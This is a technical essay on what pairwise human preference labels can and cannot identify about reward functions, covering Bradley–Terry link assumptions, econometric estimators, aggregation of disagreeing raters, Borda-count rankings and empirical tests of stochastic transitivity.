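The Bradley–Terry fit ranks Y above X, although most raters prefer X and X is the better response. Y's large margin over Z raises its fitted reward, but that margin is large because differences in clarity are easy to see. More labels in the same proportions would not change this ranking. When links differ from pair to pair, the standard model can get the ordering wrong even though the choice probabilities identify it.

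The robustness of maximum score makes it slow to converge. A small change in the weights affects the count only through pairs whose reward gap is near zero, and raters are almost evenly divided on those. Rosen and Ura cite the result that the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations, so halving it takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for ordinary estimators, whose errors shrink with the square root. Tang reports Gary Chamberlain's proof that no well-behaved estimator can reach the square-root rate under the median assumption alone.

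Rosen and Ura add that no feature can take every value on the real line in a finite dataset, even if it does in the population. They define the set of weights that would remain possible if the features could take only the observed values. If a test wrongly rejects the true weights at most 5 per cent of the time, it also rejects any other weights in this set at most 5 per cent of the time.

*Distribution free estimation of heteroskedastic binary response models using Probit/Logit criterion functions* (Khan, 2013) shows that the median-zero model is observationally equivalent to a logit or probit model whose noise scale varies with the features. The ordering proof likewise used a logistic link with a separate scale for each pair. Assuming a normal or logistic shape therefore adds no restriction if the scale is free to vary.

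Blevins and Khan (2013), in *Distribution-Free Estimation of Heteroskedastic Binary Response Models in Stata*, demonstrate an estimator of this kind on 2,000 simulated choices. The noise was uniform, with a spread that depended on the features. The estimator assumed a normal curve with a varying scale, and it gave a relative weight of 0.29 (standard error 0.04), compared with a true value of 0.3.

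### Maximum rank correlation

If the noise is independent of the features, the analyst can use more than the majorities. In *Non-parametric analysis of a generalized regression model. The maximum rank correlation estimator*, Aaron Han (1987) proposed choosing weights that rank the observations in the same order as their outcomes. For pairwise labels, the analyst matches each comparison in which raters chose the first response with each one in which they chose the second. Candidate weights b score a point for each match in which x·b is larger for the comparison where raters chose the first response. The estimate is the b with the most points.

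This works because a shared link makes the first response more likely to win when its reward gap is larger. Of two comparisons with different outcomes, the one the first response won is then more likely to have the larger gap. Maximum score compares each predicted gap with zero, so it uses the ordering of the responses. Maximum rank correlation compares predicted gaps with one another, so it also uses the ordering of the gaps.

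The extra information makes the estimate converge faster. Sherman (1993), in *The Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator*, proved that the estimator's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size and is approximately normal in large samples. Subbotin (2008), in *Essays on the Econometric Theory of Rank Regressions*, notes that the estimator can handle noise with heavy tails and has no smoothing parameters to choose, unlike other estimators with these properties. Kallus applies estimators from this literature to training language-model policies.

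But this method fails on the example of X, Y and Z. Raters choose Y over Z more often than X over Z, so the method gives clarity more weight than accuracy and ranks Y above X, just as the Bradley–Terry fit does. Leaving the shape of the link open doesn't help when the link differs between pairs. In Komarova's simulation, where the noise also depended on the features, the rank correlation estimates fell inside the identified set but covered a much smaller region. The extra precision came from assuming that the noise was independent of the features, which was false in this simulation.

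### Shape restrictions instead of a formula

Matzkin (1992), in *Nonparametric and Distribution-Free Estimation*, also drops the weighted-sum assumption. She proves that choice probabilities can identify both the reward function and the noise distribution without assuming a formula for either. According to Tang's summary, the theorem requires the noise to be independent of the features and the reward function to satisfy shape restrictions such as monotonicity, concavity and homogeneity.

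Shape restrictions are needed even with a shared link. Suppose raters compare each response only with one baseline answer, which all the responses beat. If the baseline has a reward of zero, the probability of choosing A is F(r(A)). We can square all the rewards and adjust F to compensate without changing any probability. Debreu's argument cannot rule this out, because it adds gaps among three responses, and here raters never compare two non-baseline responses directly. Matzkin's lecture slides, *Nonparametric Identification* (2021), prove that in a general model of this kind, two functions of the features are observationally equivalent exactly when one is a continuous, increasing transformation of the other.

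Homogeneity of degree one removes this freedom, because it means that multiplying all the features by some number multiplies the reward by the same number. We measure features relative to the baseline and fix the unit by giving one response a reward of 1. A response with half as much of every feature then has a reward of 0.5, and one with twice as much has a reward of 2. If the responses with rewards of 0.5, 1 and 2 beat the baseline 62, 73 and 88 per cent of the time, we have three points on the link. Other multiples give the rest of the curve. Any response that beats the baseline 88 per cent of the time must then have a reward of 2, whatever its mix of features.

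The argument needs independent noise because it uses a link measured on some responses to infer the rewards of others. It also needs a reason to assume homogeneity. Matzkin notes that economic theory provides such a reason for the profits and costs of firms in perfectly competitive markets. No similar theory implies that an answer with twice as much of every good quality is twice as good. *A Nonparametric Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* also relies on this kind of shape restriction, which it combines with Han's criterion.

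Another option is to find a feature whose effect on reward is already known, such as a bonus of known value attached to one response. Econometricians call such a feature a special regressor if it can vary widely and is independent of the noise given the other features. Matzkin credits Arthur Lewbel with showing in 2000 that a special regressor identifies the whole distribution of the quantity it is added to.

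In the earlier example with skewed noise, raters perceived a gap of −1 with probability 0.6 and a gap of 4 with probability 0.4. If we add a bonus to the better response, they always choose it when the bonus is above 1, choose it 40 per cent of the time when the bonus is between −4 and 1, and never choose it when the bonus is below −4. We can recover the two perceived gaps from where the choice rate jumps, and their probabilities from the sizes of the jumps. The average perceived gap is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 4 = 1, which is the true reward gap. With a suitable bonus, mean-zero noise is therefore enough to recover the gap, even though choices without the bonus would give it the wrong sign.

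Chen, Khan and Tang (2016), in *Informational content of special regressors in heteroskedastic binary response models*, find that a special regressor adds no identifying power for the weights if the analyst assumes only that the noise has a median of zero. It does add some if the analyst also assumes that the noise is symmetric.

### What the form of the reward supplies

With pair-specific links, the data identify an ordering, and the weighted sum turns that ordering into a direction for β. Suppose the reward is a multiple of a single feature, the number of correct steps in a proof, and responses A, B and C have 0, 1 and 3 correct steps. The reward gap between B and C is then twice the gap between A and B. We know this before collecting any labels, and the labels show only whether the multiple is positive or negative.

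A square-root reward would predict the same majorities for every pair, so no number of labels could show that the linear form is wrong. Yet the two forms can rank policies differently, as they did earlier for rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

When answers differ in several features, the majorities show how much accuracy raters would give up for a point of clarity. They can also show that no weighted sum fits, for example if this rate of exchange changes as answers become more accurate. But they can't distinguish a weighted sum from an increasing transformation of it, such as its square root, because both give the same rate of exchange. Choosing the one with the correct reward gaps therefore requires an assumption, even if the model passes every test the majorities can provide.

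Matzkin makes a related point about econometric models in general. If a function is identified only after the analyst imposes a particular form, it is unclear how robust the estimates are.

Reward models for language models usually end in a layer that computes a weighted sum. Manski's result could cover them if developers fixed the features in advance and trained only that layer, but training normally changes the features as well. A flexible enough network can represent a reward function and its square root equally well, so the weighted sum no longer restricts the reward. If links differ between pairs, the sizes of the fitted gaps then reflect the assumed link and the way the network was trained.

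## Pooling raters who disagree

So far, all raters have shared one reward function and differed only in their errors. Suppose instead that each rater i has a separate reward function r_i and follows the Bradley–Terry model with it. If every label comes from a randomly chosen, anonymous rater, the data reveal only the pooled probability:

P(A chosen over B) = the average over raters of σ(r_i(A) − r_i(B)).

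Developers usually fit a single reward function to these pooled choices. In general, this function does not equal the average of the raters' rewards, and without further assumptions no other method can recover that average from the same data.

### Two populations with the same choice probability

In one population, every rater prefers the first of two responses by the same small amount. In another, most raters prefer the first response by a larger amount, but a minority strongly prefers the second.

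| Population | Share of raters | Reward gap | Chance of choosing the first response | Pooled probability | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 100% | +0.405 | 0.600 | 0.600 | +0.405 |
| Divided | 70% | +1.769 | 0.854 | 0.600 | −0.262 |
| | 30% | −5 | 0.007 | | |

In the divided population, the pooled probability is 0.7 × 0.854 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.600, and the average gap is 0.7 × 1.769 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.262. The Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to both populations. That gap is correct for the united population but has the wrong sign for the divided one, where always giving the second response would earn a higher average reward.

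The error arises because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps. A rater with a gap of −5 chooses the second response 99.3 per cent of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change the labels. If the minority's gap were −10 instead, the pooled probability would fall only from 0.600 to 0.598, but the average gap would fall from −0.26 to −1.76. When all the gaps are small, they lie where the curve is nearly straight, so the error is minor. For example, if half the raters have a gap of 1 and half have a gap of −0.2, the average gap is 0.40 and the fitted gap is 0.37.

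Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the feature differences are normally distributed, the fitted weights are proportional to a weighted average of the raters' own weights. Each rater counts in proportion to the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first response. The variance is 0.25 for a rater who is equally likely to choose either response and 0.007 for one who chooses the same response 99.3 per cent of the time, so the most decisive raters count least.

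With three or more responses, pooled choices may not fit any Bradley–Terry model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equal-sized groups of raters, whose rewards for three responses are 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4. Converting the pooled probabilities to reward gaps gives 1.000 between the first two responses and 1.424 between the last two. These gaps sum to 2.424, but comparing the first and third responses directly gives 2.398. This mismatch could in principle reveal the disagreement, but each pair would need about 150,000 labels for the mismatch to reach twice its standard error. A single group of raters with a different link function could also produce a mismatch.

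### Why no method can recover the average

Shirali and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.1 that, for any continuous link and with at least two responses and two types of rater, no algorithm can learn the ranking of responses by average reward without information about who gave each label. This holds even if the algorithm only has to find the correct ranking more often than chance by some fixed margin, using a number of labels that may depend on the average rewards. The simplest of their three proofs works as follows.

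1. Take any population whose average rewards contain no ties. Multiply every rater's rewards by some number γ above 1, then add indifferent raters until the original raters make up a share 1/γ of the total.
2. The average rewards stay the same, because γ × 1/γ = 1.
3. As γ grows, indifferent raters supply nearly all the labels. The data therefore approach coin flips, whatever the original ranking was.
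4. An algorithm that always beat chance would have to do so on coin flips for every possible ranking at once. This is impossible, because its probabilities of giving the different rankings cannot add up to more than one.

For example, suppose every rater prefers A to B by 1. With γ = 100, the gap becomes 100 for 1 per cent of raters and zero for the rest, so raters choose A 50.5 per cent of the time. If every rater had preferred B by 1, they would choose A 49.5 per cent of the time.

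Unlimited data would not help, because the united and divided populations have identical choice probabilities. This proof alone does not establish that, since enough labels would distinguish 50.5 from 49.5 per cent. A pooled probability of 0.6 on one pair is compatible with any average gap. If 30 per cent of raters have a gap of −M and the rest have a gap of about 1.79, the average gap falls without limit as M grows. If half have a gap of M and the other half about −1.39, it rises without limit.

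Mean-zero noise caused the same problem when links could differ from pair to pair. Here, the noise is each rater's deviation from the average gap, which averages to zero across raters. Symmetry again helps. Aouad and colleagues prove that if the raters' gaps are spread symmetrically around their average, the majority chooses the response with the higher average reward. Their estimator therefore replaces the logistic loss with a count of correctly predicted labels, the criterion in Manski's maximum score method. In tests on simulated raters modelled on real users, without imposing symmetry on their preferences, the estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent of comparisons.

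The gaps in the divided population are far from symmetric, but we could not tell this, or even that the raters disagree, from labels on that pair alone. Information beyond anonymous choices may help. For example, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that response times can make the average identifiable under a particular model of how people make decisions.

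### The exception for linear links

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that treats alignment as a problem of collective choice, observe that only a linear link escapes this impossibility. Suppose every rater chooses the first response with probability

F(g) = 1/2 + g/10 for gaps between −5 and 5.

Averaging a linear function over raters gives the same result as applying it to their average gap. The pooled probability is therefore 0.541 in the united population and 0.474 in the divided one. Subtracting 1/2 and multiplying by 10 recovers the average gap in each.

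*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes a similar exception in voting. If each voter picks each option with probability equal to its utility for that voter, an option's vote count is an unbiased estimate of its total utility.

The exception applies only over a limited range of reward gaps, because a linear link would give probabilities above 1 if the gaps were large enough. Linearity is also an assumption about how people choose, so a developer cannot make it true by changing the training loss. If the raters' own links are logistic, fitting a linear model to their choices still leaves the average gap unknown.

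### What the fitted reward ranks

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a score from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the probability that it beats another response, averaged over all the others. The theorem assumes that all pairs are equally common in the data and that each response can receive any reward. Shirali and colleagues extend it to responses that appear with unequal frequencies.

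Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Let z be a comparison response drawn at random from those in the dataset. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) to zero gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y chosen over z).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher fitted reward. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to Zermelo, who assumed that the choice probabilities came from a Bradley–Terry model. The proof doesn't need that assumption, so it also covers pooled choices.

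Borda count measures how often a response wins, but not how much each win matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

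Borda count can also favour a response that nobody likes very much. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, three equal-sized groups of raters compare summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average reward | Average win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

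The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest fitted reward. Whether this is a fault depends on the aim. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours broadly acceptable compromises, and that critics object that it ranks bland options above distinctive ones.

Pooling can also combine different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels gave the harmful answer a higher reward for 52 per cent of these prompts, compared with 4 per cent for the one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25 per cent for the one trained on both. This result is consistent with the theorem but does not test it directly,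 because a neural network cannot give every response an independent reward.

### Dependence on which pairs raters see

When all raters share one reward function and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the mix of pairs in the dataset affects only the precision of the estimates, provided the comparisons connect the responses. When raters disagree, the mix can change the fitted ranking even with unlimited labels. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equal groups.

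| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Changing how often C is sampled, or how noisy raters' choices are, can reverse the fitted ranking of A and B even when the average rewards stay the same. In direct comparisons, raters choose B over A slightly more than half the time. But A beats C 57 per cent of the time, and B beats C only 52 per cent of the time, so comparisons with C favour A. If A and B appear equally often in the dataset, the fitted reward ranks B above A when C makes up 2 per cent of the sampled responses, but A above B when C makes up 4 per cent. When all three responses are equally common, A ranks first, but doubling the noise in every rater's choices puts B ahead of A.

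Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards for political groups from their answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. They then calculated how Borda count would rank the answer options under different sampling frequencies. For 306 questions, some change from equal frequencies altered the ranking, and for 136 it altered the top option. These rankings come from a model fitted to survey answers, not from actual pairwise labels, but they suggest the problem also arises outside contrived examples.

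Language models make such shifts likely because they often produce many versions of the same answer. Each paraphrase of C gives C more weight in the other responses' Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but it requires choosing how to measure closeness. Rawat concludes that pooling comparisons does not recover a neutral human preference, because the score also reflects the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss.

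The Borda result applies less directly when each pair has only one label. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi et al., 2025) shows that reward fitting then gives the highest reward to any response that beats every other in the data. With several labels per pair, a response can win every majority vote and still not get the highest reward. But a single label records only one rater's choice. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, that label favours B 40 per cent of the time, so a reward function that matches the recorded labels may not match the preferences of most raters.

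### Cycles and richer representations

Sometimes pooled choices do not define an ordering. Suppose three equal groups rank three responses A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, and each group gives its favourite a reward of 6, its second choice 3 and its last choice 0. Raters then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 64 per cent of the time. Each rater's rewards are consistent, but no single reward function fits this cycle, even if every pair of responses has its own link function.

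*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how such cycles interact with a reward model's internal representation of responses. It compares the model's loss with the lowest loss any predictor of the pooled probabilities could achieve, and splits the excess into two parts. *Embedding loss* arises when the representation does not distinguish responses that raters treat differently. *Agreement cost* arises when no scalar reward fits the probabilities that can be predicted from the representation.

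In their example, each response in the cycle beats the next two-thirds of the time, as would happen if raters in the three groups never made mistakes. If a representation does not distinguish A from C, their rewards must be equal, even though most raters prefer C to A. A representation that distinguishes all three responses has no embedding loss, but the gaps around the cycle add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, instead of zero.

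Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and on human preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they made the representation more detailed, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If a detailed representation keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, an unrestricted reward model can assign the same rewards under both, so its lowest possible total cannot rise with the added detail. Any rise must therefore come from how the rewards were constrained or fitted, not from disagreement alone. In the three-response example, the best fit gives all three responses equal rewards under either representation, so the added detail lowers embedding loss and raises agreement cost by the same amount.

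### Whether the average is the right target

If we call the fitted reward wrong because it differs from the average, we assume that one rater's unit of reward is worth the same as another's. The raters' choices do not establish this, because they show each rater's rewards only relative to that rater's own noise. Liu and colleagues describe a common model that makes this dependence on noise explicit by multiplying each rater's reward gaps by a consistency parameter.

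In the divided population, the minority's gap of −5 could mean that these raters care a great deal, or that they care moderately but choose very consistently. If their noise is one-fifth of the majority's, their gap is −1 in the majority's units, and the average gap becomes 0.7 × 1.769 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.94. The first response is then better on average, as the fitted reward implied. The fitted reward's failure to recover the average may therefore not be a defect, since the average is undefined until someone decides how to compare units across people. Borda count avoids that decision by treating each label as one vote.

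Aouad and colleagues defend the average by citing a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from assumptions about rational choice under risk, but choosing the weights still requires a comparison between people. Shirali and colleagues argue instead that, because each type of rater has a free additive constant, a rule for combining rewards should rank responses the same way whatever those constants are. They show that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums do so. Maximising the reward of the worst-off group fails, for instance, because adding 10 to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off. But they take each type's unit as given. If the units were free as well, the average would also fail, because doubling one group's rewards could reverse the ranking by average reward.

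Gölz and colleagues assume that raters' utilities are comparable and lie between 0 and 1. This assumption limits how much average utility a method can lose. Suppose each rater labels one pair, and raters choose the better response 99.3 per cent of the time when the two utilities differ by 1, the largest possible gap. Then, for any method, there is a population in which it achieves at most about 40 per cent of the best possible average utility. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can do much worse when a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy. The guarantee is only as meaningful as the scale, which treats the gap between 0 and 1 as equally important for every rater.

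Doubts about comparisons between people weaken the case for the average, but they do not justify the fitted reward. Its ranking of A and B can depend on whether C makes up 2 or 4 per cent of the sampled responses, which is irrelevant to how good A and B are on any account of welfare. Some comparisons between people are also less doubtful than others. Most people would agree that learning about a grant matters more to a student who could not otherwise afford college than skipping a paragraph matters to one who could. That judgement is based on what happens to the students, which their choices between chatbot answers do not show.

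## Which assumptions human raters satisfy

Each assumption about the link rules out some choice probabilities, so data could show it is false. Suppose raters choose response 1 over response 2 with probability 0.7 and response 2 over response 3 with probability 0.8. The table shows what each assumption implies about how often they would choose response 1 over response 3.

| Assumption | Condition on three responses | Probability of choosing 1 over 3 |
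|---|---|---|
| Logistic link | Log-odds add up | 0.903 |
| Normal link | Gaps read from the normal curve add up | 0.914 |
| Unknown link shared by all pairs | Strong stochastic transitivity, without ties | Above 0.8 |
| Links that may differ from pair to pair | Weak stochastic transitivity | Above 0.5 |
| A ranking drawn at random for each choice | Triangle inequality | At least 0.5 |

A fourth response adds the quadruple condition to the requirements for a shared link.

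### What would refute each assumption

The Bradley–Terry model requires the log-odds of choosing 1 over 3 to equal the sum of the log-odds for the other two comparisons. Writing P(1, 2) for the probability of choosing 1 over 2, we can rearrange this as

P(1, 2) × P(2, 3) × P(3, 1) = P(2, 1) × P(3, 2) × P(1, 3).

Kornbrot (1978), in *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model*, calls this the product rule for binary preference. If a rater makes the three choices independently, the left-hand side is the probability of the cycle in which she picks 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, and the right-hand side is the probability of the reverse cycle. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that the two cycles are equally common, each with a probability of 0.054 in the example.

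A rater who follows the model exactly will therefore give cyclic answers about 11 per cent of the time. *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings* counts an intransitivity whenever someone prefers statement A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a count includes both real cycles in a person's preferences and ordinary errors.

Suppose response 1 beats response 2 at least half the time, and 2 beats 3 at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires 1 to beat 3 at least as often as 1 beats 2 and at least as often as 2 beats 3. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a proof by Tversky and Russo that this is equivalent to the following rule, although ties need separate treatment. If X beats Z more often than Y beats Z, then X must also beat any other response more often than Y does.

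Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if most raters choose 1 over 2 and most choose 2 over 3, then most choose 1 over 3. A cycle of majorities would violate it.

The last row of the table comes from Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They assume that a person always has a consistent ranking, but that the ranking may change between choices. Any ranking that puts 1 above 2 and 2 above 3 also puts 1 above 3. The first two conditions hold together with probability at least P(1, 2) + P(2, 3) − 1, so P(1, 3) must be at least that large. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models satisfy this inequality too, because drawing noise for all the responses at once produces a random ranking.

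In one example, a professor always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to that day's class, and she teaches near a different one on each of three days. Over many weeks she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, although her ranking is consistent on any given day. A second professor chooses the first place over the second 90 per cent of the time, the second over the third 90 per cent of the time, and the first over the third only 70 per cent of the time. These majorities form an ordering, but no mixture of rankings could produce these percentages, because the last would have to be at least 80 per cent.

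### How many labels the tests need

To distinguish the logistic link from the normal link in the example, we must distinguish a probability of 0.903 from one of 0.914. If we already knew the other two probabilities exactly, this difference would equal two standard errors after about 3,000 comparisons of responses 1 and 3. With that many comparisons, the observed difference would still fall below two standard errors in about half of all samples. Detecting the difference 80 per cent of the time takes about 5,700 comparisons.

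In practice we would have to estimate all three probabilities. If we label each pair equally often, separating the two links by two standard errors takes about 5,300 labels per pair. Wider gaps between the items reduce the number of labels needed, up to a point. If 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 3 with probability 0.9 each, the logistic link predicts that 1 beats 3 with probability 0.988, and the normal link predicts 0.995. About 1,000 comparisons of 1 and 3 are then enough, if we know the other two probabilities.

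Coarser conditions are much easier to test. If raters actually chose 3 over 1 in 60 per cent of comparisons, 100 labels on that pair would put the result two standard errors from an even split.

An analyst can gain power by combining many conditions into one test of overall fit. Kornbrot compared this approach with testing conditions separately, using two students' judgements of loudness. The overall tests were more powerful but worse at showing which part of a model was wrong. Her students sorted sounds into categories instead of comparing them in pairs, so her results provide little evidence about the link in paired comparisons.

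### Why one label per pair is not enough

A single label on a pair can't contradict a predicted probability, because either outcome is possible under any probability strictly between 0 and 1. To test a link function on data with one label per pair, we need a reason to treat different pairs as having the same choice probability.

If a reward model predicts a gap of about 2.2 for each of 1,000 different pairs, then under the logistic link the response it scores higher should win about 900 of the comparisons. Because this tests the link and the reward model together, a result of only 850 wins could mean that the link is wrong, that the model overestimated the gaps, or that some raters clicked at random.

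We can't test the conditions in the table on datasets with only two responses to each prompt, because none of the conditions applies to a single pair. Even with a million labels on every pair, we could fit the results perfectly with either the logistic or the normal link by choosing a suitable reward gap for each prompt. The same is true of any set of comparisons without a closed loop. Testing the link alone requires at least three responses to the same prompt, with repeated labels on all three pairs.

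### A test for a given link

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test of whether any set of rewards, combined with a chosen link, could have produced the data. They measure misfit as roughly the root-mean-square difference, across pairs, between the true choice probabilities and the closest ones the model can produce.

The test works as follows.

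1. Split the labels on each pair into two halves.
2. Use the first half to find the best-fitting rewards, and calculate the choice probability F that they predict for each pair.
3. Use the second half to estimate (p − F)² for each pair, where p is the true choice probability.
4. Add up these estimates, and reject the model if the total is too large.

In the third step, squaring the observed share would overestimate p², because sampling error adds to the square. If one response wins Z of k comparisons, Makur and Singh instead use Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)), which equals p² on average. This formula needs at least two labels in the second half, so the test ignores any pair with only one label.

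The paper also shows that if raters compare every pair of n items k times, the smallest misfit any test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). Quadrupling the labels on each pair therefore halves it. Adding items while keeping k fixed also makes smaller misfits detectable, because more pairs contribute evidence. But the number of pairs grows with the square of n, so a fixed total number of labels can detect smaller misfits when it covers fewer items. The theorem does not specify the constant of proportionality.

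If raters compare only some of the pairs, the upper and lower bounds depend on n differently, but both still fall as 1/√k. The test can also work when the comparisons leave the items in separate groups, because the model may still fail within a group.

Makur and Singh applied the test to votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where people compare answers from two language models. They started with the five models that appeared most often and increased the number to 21. For each group, they split the votes at random many times. They set the rejection threshold so that the test statistic would exceed it 5 per cent of the time on data simulated from a correct preference model. With small groups, about 10 per cent of the splits exceeded the threshold under both links. With 21 models, around 60 per cent did. They conclude that groups of about nine fit well.

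A larger group makes the test more sensitive, so the rise from 10 to 60 per cent may reflect a misfit that was already there among the first nine rather than a fit that gets worse as the group grows. The results give no reason to prefer either link, since the logistic and normal models both failed at 21.

Something other than the link may have caused the misfit. The items in this test are chatbots, and each choice probability averages over many users and prompts. One chatbot might be better at poems and another at proofs. Even if every vote followed the Bradley–Terry model, averaging over prompts could produce probabilities that no single set of chatbot scores would fit. Makur and Singh also separated votes by which answer came first. Both models predict the same result in either order, so a preference for the first answer would count as a misfit.

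### Repeated choices between gambles

In the best-known experiment on transitivity, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) asked people to choose between five gambles, two at a time. Gambles with larger prizes had smaller chances of winning. Each participant chose between every pair 20 times, with other choices in between so that they would not remember their earlier answers. Preferences among these gambles can form cycles because someone might ignore a small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but take the better odds when the difference is large.

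Tversky concluded that some people's majority choices formed cycles. But he had selected his eight participants from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to intransitive choices. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne re-analysed his data with a statistical test suited to inequalities, and found that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity remained significant.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested the same data against the triangle inequalities. Five gambles give 20 of these inequalities, and six of the eight participants violated at least one, but only one participant's violations were statistically significant. They report that a Bayesian model comparison by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson favoured Tversky's conclusion, but object that it did not include a mixture of rankings.

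They also repeated the experiment with 18 students, without selecting them in advance. One set of gambles used Tversky's prizes, updated to 2007 dollars. The gambles in the second set all had the same average payoff, and the third set offered prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Each student again chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times, making 818 choices in all, including practice rounds and distractors.

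The 18 students and three sets of gambles gave 54 sets of choices. Only two violated the triangle inequalities significantly, and both came from the same student. In 36 sets, the observed choices satisfied every inequality (this is the count in the article's table; the figure in its text is 23). Regenwetter and colleagues also simulated choices from 1,000 sets of probabilities that violated the inequalities, and their test detected the violation in 77 per cent of them. They drew these probabilities uniformly from outside the permitted region, so the test would presumably be less likely to detect violations near the region's edge.

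The number of cyclic triads did not reliably show which sets of choices violated the inequalities. The two sets with significant violations contained 29 and 46 cyclic triads, while some of the sets that satisfied the inequalities perfectly contained more than 29. Regenwetter and colleagues give an extreme example with 102 objects in a consistent order, where reversing a single preference creates one cyclic triad if the two objects are two places apart and 100 if they are the top and bottom objects.

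These experiments are good evidence that individuals' choices rarely contradict a mixture of orderings, and Iverson and Falmagne's analysis found little evidence against a single ordering. But the experiments can't prove that preferences are transitive. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and the reverse the other half, chooses each option in a pair 50 per cent of the time. She would pass every test in the table without ever having a consistent ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data.

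### Strong transitivity fares worse

Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) reviewed several decades of research on choice in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* and found that many violations of consistency principles are systematic. According to *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, their review found plentiful evidence that people violate strong stochastic transitivity, but little that they violate the weak form. That paper also proposes a model of choices between lotteries in which violations of strong transitivity can be systematic, but violations of weak transitivity come only from random variation.

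This could happen with written answers. Suppose X is a good answer with a reward of 0.35, Y is the same answer with a spelling mistake and a reward of 0.25, and Z takes a different approach and has a reward of 0. X and Y are easy to compare, so the difference between their noise terms has a standard deviation of only 0.06, compared with 1 for each of the other two pairs.

| Comparison | Reward gap | Choice probability |
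|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Y over Z | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| X over Z | 0.35 | 0.64 |

Strong transitivity would require X to beat Z at least 95 per cent of the time. The majorities still rank the three answers correctly, but their margins are misleading. Applying the logistic link to the first two rows would make the spelling mistake seem more than seven times as important as the difference between Y and Z, when it is actually less than half as important.

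These violations are evidence against every model with a strictly increasing shared link, including the logistic one, and against the weaker model that Ryan studied, in which choice probabilities need not depend on the difference between the rewards.

### Labels on model outputs

Language model answers are longer than descriptions of gambles and differ in more ways, and a rater usually judges each pair only once. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated choice probabilities in four preference datasets. Most pairs were close calls in PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, while one response was usually the clear favourite in Skywork. For some of these datasets, they obtained the probabilities by calibrating an existing preference model. These estimates help show how hard the pairs are to judge, but they are not an independent test of the link function because they depend partly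 on the model's assumptions.

Agreement between raters depends on how close the call is. If a share p of careful raters prefers one response, two of them chosen at random agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)².

| Share preferring the more popular response | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |

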